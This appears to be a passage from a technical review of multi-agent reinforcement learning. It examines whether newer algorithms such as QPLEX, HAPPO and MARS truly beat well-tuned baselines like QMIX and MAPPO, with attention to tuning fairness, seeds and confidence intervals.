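Several research teams have rerun published comparisons with improved baselines. The older algorithms often match the newer ones and sometimes outperform them. The conclusions we can draw about a newer method depend on how precise the new results are and on which tasks it loses its lead.

Suppose a paper reports that its method beats a baseline by 20 percentage points. Another team tunes the baseline properly, repeats the comparison and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the lead:

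| New interval for the lead | Conclusion about the method |
|---|---|
| −2 to +2 on every map | No benefit worth having on these maps |
| +3 to +7 on average | A benefit, but a smaller one than the paper claimed |
| +15 to +25 on one map, −2 to +2 on the others | A benefit confined to certain tasks |
| −15 to +20 on average | None, because the repeat was too noisy |

### QMIX and its successors

Many of the algorithms that followed QMIX try to relax its monotonicity condition, which can make QMIX miss the best pair of actions. Consider a game in which two agents each choose among three actions. The team earns 12 if both choose the first action, loses 12 if only one does, and gets 0 otherwise. While the partner still chooses at random, the first action loses 4 points on average, so QMIX can settle on a pair of actions worth 0. WQMIX gives a lower weight $\alpha$ to joint actions that turned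 out no better than the network predicted, so that rare successes count for more. QPLEX applies the monotonicity condition to advantages, and Qatten uses an attention mechanism to decide how much each agent's value counts.

The papers that introduced these algorithms reported better results than QMIX on SMAC. Hu and colleagues had raised QMIX's win rate by at least 90 percentage points on three hard maps by tuning it, and they tested the newer algorithms with similar settings. The table gives average scores across maps in per cent, using the median of five runs on each map. The last two columns are recalculated from the scores for individual maps.

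| Algorithm | Published average | Nine Hard and Super-Hard maps | Seven maps not used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 94.9 | 94.3 | 97.7 |
| Qatten | 92.7 | 92.7 | 97.4 |
| QPLEX | 92.5 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| VDN | 91.2 | 90.4 | 97.3 |
| WQMIX | 90.5 | 89.8 | 94.6 |

The published averages appear to include a tenth task, a predator-prey game, for every algorithm except Qatten. Leaving it out doesn't change the algorithms' ranking. But without the two maps on which Hu and colleagues chose the hyperparameters, QMIX, Qatten and VDN are within half a point of each other.

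Five runs per algorithm are too few to support such a fine ranking. On most of the nine maps, all five algorithms win nearly every battle, so the noise comes mainly from the two hardest maps. If the standard deviation between seeds is 15 points on those two maps and zero on the rest, the difference between two nine-map averages has a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. QMIX's lead of 2.4 points over QPLEX is within that margin. Its lead of 4.6 points over WQMIX is larger than the margin, but a standard deviation of 20 points would widen the margin to 4.7 and put that lead within it too.

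The results are more useful as evidence against a large benefit, because even with the wider margin, QPLEX is unlikely to beat QMIX by more than about 2 points on these maps at these settings.

The tuning was not perfectly equal either. Hu and colleagues gave VDN and WQMIX the same settings as QMIX because they found that similar settings suited all the value-based algorithms. Their search grid leaves out $\alpha$, the setting specific to WQMIX. They also cut QPLEX's mixing network from 476,000 parameters to 152,000 to bring the networks closer in size. Either choice could have lowered an affected algorithm's score by a few points, which is enough to change the ranking.

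A benefit that disappears on SMAC may still exist on other tasks. Hu and colleagues argue that SMAC suits QMIX because most of the reward comes from damage and kills, which can be divided fairly among the agents. They suggest that QMIX's successors may suit tasks where the reward can't be divided this way.

*Unreal-MAP*, by a different group (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger gap in a game where two teams compete to hold a flag. MAPPO controlled the opposing team. Between 100,000 and 150,000 episodes into training, QPLEX won 97% of games and QMIX won 1%. Both used Adam, a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.6$, as in the improved QMIX for SMAC, so outdated defaults for these settings can't explain the result. But the study used standard settings instead of tuning each algorithm for this game, and QMIX might have needed different ones.

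Sometimes a change to the task makes the new algorithm unnecessary. In the three-action game, Hu and colleagues reduced the penalty from 12 to 0.5, and QMIX then found the best pair of actions.

### Simple baselines on recorded games

In offline MARL, algorithms learn only from recorded games. Formanek and colleagues examined five offline papers from leading venues to see whether simple methods could match the best published results. The papers had introduced the algorithms MAICQ, OMAR, MADT, CFCQL and OMIGA.

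Formanek and colleagues trained their own baselines on the original data, where they could get it, and compared the results with the scores reported in the papers. Where a paper had used a modified environment, they used the same modification. Running every algorithm's original code on its original data would have been the best test, but much of the code was missing or broken.

They chose two baselines for tasks with discrete actions and two for tasks with continuous ones:

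- **Discrete actions:** behaviour cloning and independent Q-learning with conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't support, because an offline learner can't try them to correct an overestimate.
- **Continuous actions:** independent DDPG with an added imitation term, and MADDPG with CQL.

The evaluation used fixed hyperparameters within each environment, ten training seeds per dataset and 32 episodes to test the final policies. On 35 of the 47 datasets, the better of the two baselines matched or beat the best published score.

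#### Five algorithms called "multi-agent CQL"

All five papers had compared their method with a multi-agent version of CQL and reported that theirs was better. But CQL was designed for one agent, and the papers had extended it in different ways:

| New algorithm in the paper | Description of its multi-agent CQL | Public code for that baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MAICQ | Loss function and value decomposition | Single-agent version only |
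| OMAR | CQL added to MADDPG | Continuous actions only |
| MADT | CQL with a "mixing network" | None |
| CFCQL | A "naive extension" with a loss function | Complete |
| OMIGA | Value decomposition and a policy constraint | None |

To see how much this matters, Formanek and colleagues trained two algorithms that could reasonably share the name, QMIX with CQL and MADDPG with CQL. The MADDPG version did better on the SMAC map 8m, and the QMIX version did better on 5m_vs_6m. A baseline's strength could therefore depend on which version a paper used, even if the name stayed the same.

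MADDPG with CQL performed poorly as a baseline in several earlier papers. Formanek and colleagues' own implementation was one of the four baselines that did so well in their comparison, which suggests the earlier implementations were weak.

#### What copied scores can show

A baseline "matches" a published score here if a t-test finds no significant difference between them. If the published score comes from five runs, the baseline's comes from ten, and both have a standard deviation of 15% of the published score, the averages would have to differ by about 19% to be significantly different. Some of the 35 results may therefore be matches only because the data are noisy.

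Choosing the better of two baselines for each dataset also makes the baseline results stronger than either algorithm's would be alone. In a separate set of tests on nine simulated-robot datasets, independent DDPG had the higher final return on six and MADDPG on three.

Other choices made the test harder for the baselines. The baselines used one set of hyperparameters per environment and were scored at the end of training, whereas a published score might come from an earlier point where the agents did better. Readers can't easily check this for two of the five papers, which don't report how often the agents were tested.

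Missing data also limit the result. Another 70 datasets, including all those created for the MAICQ and MADT papers, were unavailable because of broken links, failed downloads or recordings that were never public.

The study gives good reason to doubt that newer algorithms are generally better than simple ones. It doesn't rule out that their ideas help, because nobody added those ideas to the improved baselines. An idea that raises a weak baseline's score from 50 to 60 might also raise a strong baseline's from 70 to 75. Formanek and colleagues themselves consider most of the field's contributions valuable.

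#### When to stop, and other guidelines

On 8m, QMIX with CQL led behaviour cloning after 25,000 updates but trailed it after 50,000. This reversal is a bigger problem offline than it would be in ordinary MARL, where a researcher can test the agents regularly in a simulator and keep the best copy. Offline methods are for situations where such tests may be impossible or expensive, and without tests nobody would know to stop at 25,000 updates. Choosing the stopping point from test games uses information that wouldn't be available in practice.

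Formanek and colleagues propose guidelines for offline papers, which include:

- two or three environments with three or four scenarios each, and recordings of both good and mixed play
- three or four baselines, usually including behaviour cloning, with public code for any new baseline
- the same number of training updates for every algorithm within an environment, and no use of test results to steer training
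- ten seeds, with the average final score, its standard deviation and a test of significance

Reporting the final policy is sensible here, although the protocol for ordinary cooperative tasks uses the best one. The guidelines fix the length of training but not the number of hyperparameter trials, so researchers could follow all of them and still tune their own method more than the baselines.

### HAPPO and updating agents in turn

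Some newer algorithms address a specific weakness of MAPPO. Its agents all improve their policies against their teammates' old behaviour, so changes that would each help alone can lower the team's reward when combined. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose a number and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers.

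Suppose the agents' average choices are −0.25 and 0.25, for an expected reward of about −0.06, and each average can move by at most 1 per update. The first agent does best to move up to 0.75 because its partner's average is positive, and the second does best to move down to −0.75 because its partner's is negative. Either move alone would raise the expected reward to about 0.19, but both together lower it to about −0.56. If the second agent waits until the first has moved, it will instead move up to 1.25, and the expected reward will be about 0.94.

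Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) updates the agents one after another, in a new random order each time. For the agent in position $m$, it replaces the advantage in PPO's clipped objective with

$$M_m = \hat{A} \prod_{j<m} \rho_j$$

where $\rho_j$ is the policy ratio of the agent in position $j$, which has already been through its update. If the earlier agents have made their part of a joint action more likely, that action counts for more in the next agent's update.

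Kuba and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers the team's expected return. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2023)* extends the guarantee to a wider family of algorithms. The proofs assume exact advantages and an exact solution at each update, but the implementations take a few gradient steps on sampled experience.

*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates (2026)* points out that the products can also become noisy in large teams. If nine agents have each raised or lowered the probability of their action by 20%, the tenth agent's advantage could be multiplied by anything from 0.13 to 5.2.

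#### HAPPO's results and the MAPPO baseline

MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO (a related method based on TRPO) all reached a 100% win rate on the three SMAC maps that Kuba and colleagues tested. Their evidence that HAPPO is better therefore comes from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides a simulated robot's body among several agents. HAPPO and HATRPO beat IPPO and MAPPO on every robot task, and the gap grew with the number of agents.

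The PPO baselines had the same settings as HAPPO, including a policy learning rate of 0.000005, five epochs, one minibatch and a clipping parameter of 0.2. This learning rate was 100 times lower than the one Kuba and colleagues used on SMAC, and they don't list a separate search for MAPPO. HATRPO's limit on policy changes did vary between tasks. Using the same settings made it simple to compare MAPPO and HAPPO, but those settings may have suited HAPPO better.

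Parameter sharing is another possible explanation, because MAPPO's agents shared a network and HAPPO's did not. Kuba and colleagues tested this with HATRPO, which still beat MAPPO when HATRPO's agents shared parameters, and also beat a version of MAPPO with separate networks. Sharing alone therefore can't explain HATRPO's lead on the tasks they tested.

They also give a theoretical argument against sharing one policy among all agents. In a game with $n$ agents where half must choose 0 and the other half 1, with the groups fixed in advance, a shared policy can earn at most $2/2^n$ of the best possible reward. With ten agents, that is about 0.2%. The argument doesn't apply if the policy receives each agent's ID.

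#### A contrary result

In *Unreal-MAP*, Hu, Fu and colleagues tested HAPPO on four tasks involving battles between mixed teams of vehicles and drones, the kind of task its developers expected it to be useful for. HAPPO did worse than MAPPO on all four, a result the paper describes as "different from previous research". HAPPO's training was very unstable in larger teams, which fits the concern about noisy products.

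This comparison has its own weaknesses. MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO all used a learning rate of 0.001, 200 times the rate in the robot experiments, and their main settings were standardised rather than tuned. All three also used parameter sharing, although Kuba and colleagues had found that sharing hurt HATRPO. But Hu, Fu and colleagues found that separate networks performed worse, so sharing probably wasn't the main reason for HAPPO's low scores.

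HAPPO did better in some games with several competing teams. Against one team controlled by MAPPO, it won 77% of the later games, compared with 50% for a MAPPO learner. Against two MAPPO teams, HAPPO won 71% and the MAPPO learner won 78%, a difference well within the spread. These results are consistent with HAPPO helping only on certain tasks, but confirming this would require tuning both algorithms separately on the same tasks.

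### Choosing actions in turn

The Multi-Agent Transformer and Sable extend the sequential approach from training to play by generating agents' actions one after another, so each choice can depend on earlier ones. In their standard form, they also process the whole team's observations together, whereas each MAPPO agent acts only on local information.

A lead over MAPPO therefore combines the benefits of the new architecture and of sharing information during play. Even perfect tuning of MAPPO wouldn't separate the two. A PPO policy that also receives every agent's observation would be a more informative baseline. If the sequence model still won, its architecture would be a more likely reason.

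### MARS and a carefully tuned MAPPO

In *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues introduced MARS as a replacement for PPO's clipping. The evidence for MARS is stronger because they tuned the hyperparameters of its MAPPO baseline separately on every task. They based the search ranges for the shared settings on those in the Sable paper.

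MARS addresses two problems. One is that PPO's clip doesn't pull a ratio back once it has passed the limit. The other arises in a related method, MASPO, which replaces the clip with the penalty $(\rho-1)^2$. This never exceeds 1 as an action's probability falls towards zero. An agent might then almost stop using a good action because a teammate's mistake made it look bad. MARS uses the penalty

$$\psi(\rho) = \rho + \frac{1}{\rho} - 2$$

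which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease in probability equally. Both give a penalty of 8.1. If the probability falls to a hundredth of its old value, the penalty rises to about 98, compared with 0.98 for MASPO.

The comparison covers 47 tasks in eight environments, with ten seeds per task. These are the interquartile means of the normalised returns:

| Environment | MAPPO | MARS |
|---|---|---|
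| RWARE (warehouse robots) | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| PaxMen (maze exploration) | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| AeroJAX (aerial combat) | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| SMAX | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Particle environments | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| JaxNav (robot navigation) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Search and Rescue | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Connector (routing) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

MARS beat both MAPPO and MASPO by a statistically significant margin in six of eight environments, but its lead over MAPPO was 0.03 or less in five of the eight. The three large gains are in RWARE, PaxMen and AeroJAX, and the MARS paper introduced the last two. RWARE is the best evidence of the three because it predates the paper and the confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.34 to 0.40 for MAPPO and 0.69 to 0.72 for MARS.

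MARS had a larger tuning budget than MAPPO, 80 trials to 40, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The ranges searched could matter more. The search capped MAPPO's clipping parameter at 0.2, but allowed MARS a target of up to a tenfold increase in an action's probability. In a warehouse where successful deliveries are rare, larger updates might help the agents learn from the few they make.

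Wijesundara and colleagues compared MARS with a version of MAPPO that has separate upper and lower limits, and searched the same ranges for both methods. MARS still had higher or more stable returns, which supports their view that the shape of the penalty matters. But the comparison covered only two tasks, one from AeroJAX and one from JaxNav, so it doesn't show whether wider limits would have helped MAPPO match MARS on RWARE or PaxMen.

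The search also covered two, four and eight minibatches for MAPPO but not one, which is among the most important settings that Yu and colleagues recommend. MARS had the same restriction, but its penalty may make it less sensitive to many gradient steps on the same data. A run of MAPPO on RWARE with one minibatch and the wider clipping limits would test both possibilities.
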